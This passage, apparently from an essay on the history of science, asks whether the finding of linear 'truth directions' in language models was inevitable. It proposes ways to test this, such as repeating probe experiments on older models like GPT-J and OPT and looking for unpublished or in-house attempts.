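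The form was the least determined of the four. Li, Lin and Wu remark that Alonzo Church's approach to computation could have become standard instead of Alan Turing's, and that science would still have advanced. Similarly, if Azaria and Mitchell's paper had come first and attracted the most followers, researchers might now speak of truth classifiers instead of truth directions, and might have spent less effort on steering. If the first teams had chosen false sentences with strong associations, such as those about Obama and Chicago, they might have called it a recall signal. In Clancy's distinction between main ideas and their details, the broad finding is a main idea and the single direction is a detail.

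### Evidence that would settle more of it

A count of published papers cannot do much more to separate inevitability from chance. Four other kinds of evidence could.

| Evidence | Would favour inevitability | Would favour chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished attempts from 2021 and 2022 | Several teams had succeeded without publishing | Few had tried, or many had tried and failed |
| The 2023 tests repeated on older models | Clear separation in GPT-J and OPT | Weak separation until LLaMA |
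| Records from inside companies | Staff had found the same thing on their own models | They had the weights for years and never looked |
| Starting dates of the 2023 projects | Teams began before LLaMA or the paper on contrast-consistent search | Teams began within weeks of one or the other |

Unpublished attempts would be the most informative evidence, because they would help show how many people tried, the number Merton said was missing. If ten attempts failed for every one that succeeded, the two successes of 2022 and 2023 were partly luck. Old code repositories, rejected conference submissions and researchers' recollections could reveal some of the failed attempts, although people remember successes better than failures.

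The easiest check is to repeat the tests on older models, since anyone can still download GPT-J and OPT. A researcher would fit the same linear probes to each model's activations on Marks and Tegmark's plain and negated sentences, with an untrained copy of the model as a control. If the probes clearly separated true sentences from false ones in GPT-J, that would mean the finding had been available since 2021 and a lack of interest caused the delay. Weak separation would support the view that the finding had to wait for better models, but researchers could have obtained such models in other ways than through Meta's release of LLaMA.

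Private research inside companies comes closest to a natural experiment on whether the finding was inevitable. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians, cut off from each other for decades, developed different specialities. In the early 1990s, an American found that Soviet colleagues had already done a great deal of work on a problem that had puzzled him for twenty years. Similarly, staff at OpenAI could have studied GPT-3 from 2020 onwards without telling anyone outside the company. If their records included a truth probe from 2020 or 2021, that would be another independent discovery, made without open weights or the papers of 2022 and 2023.
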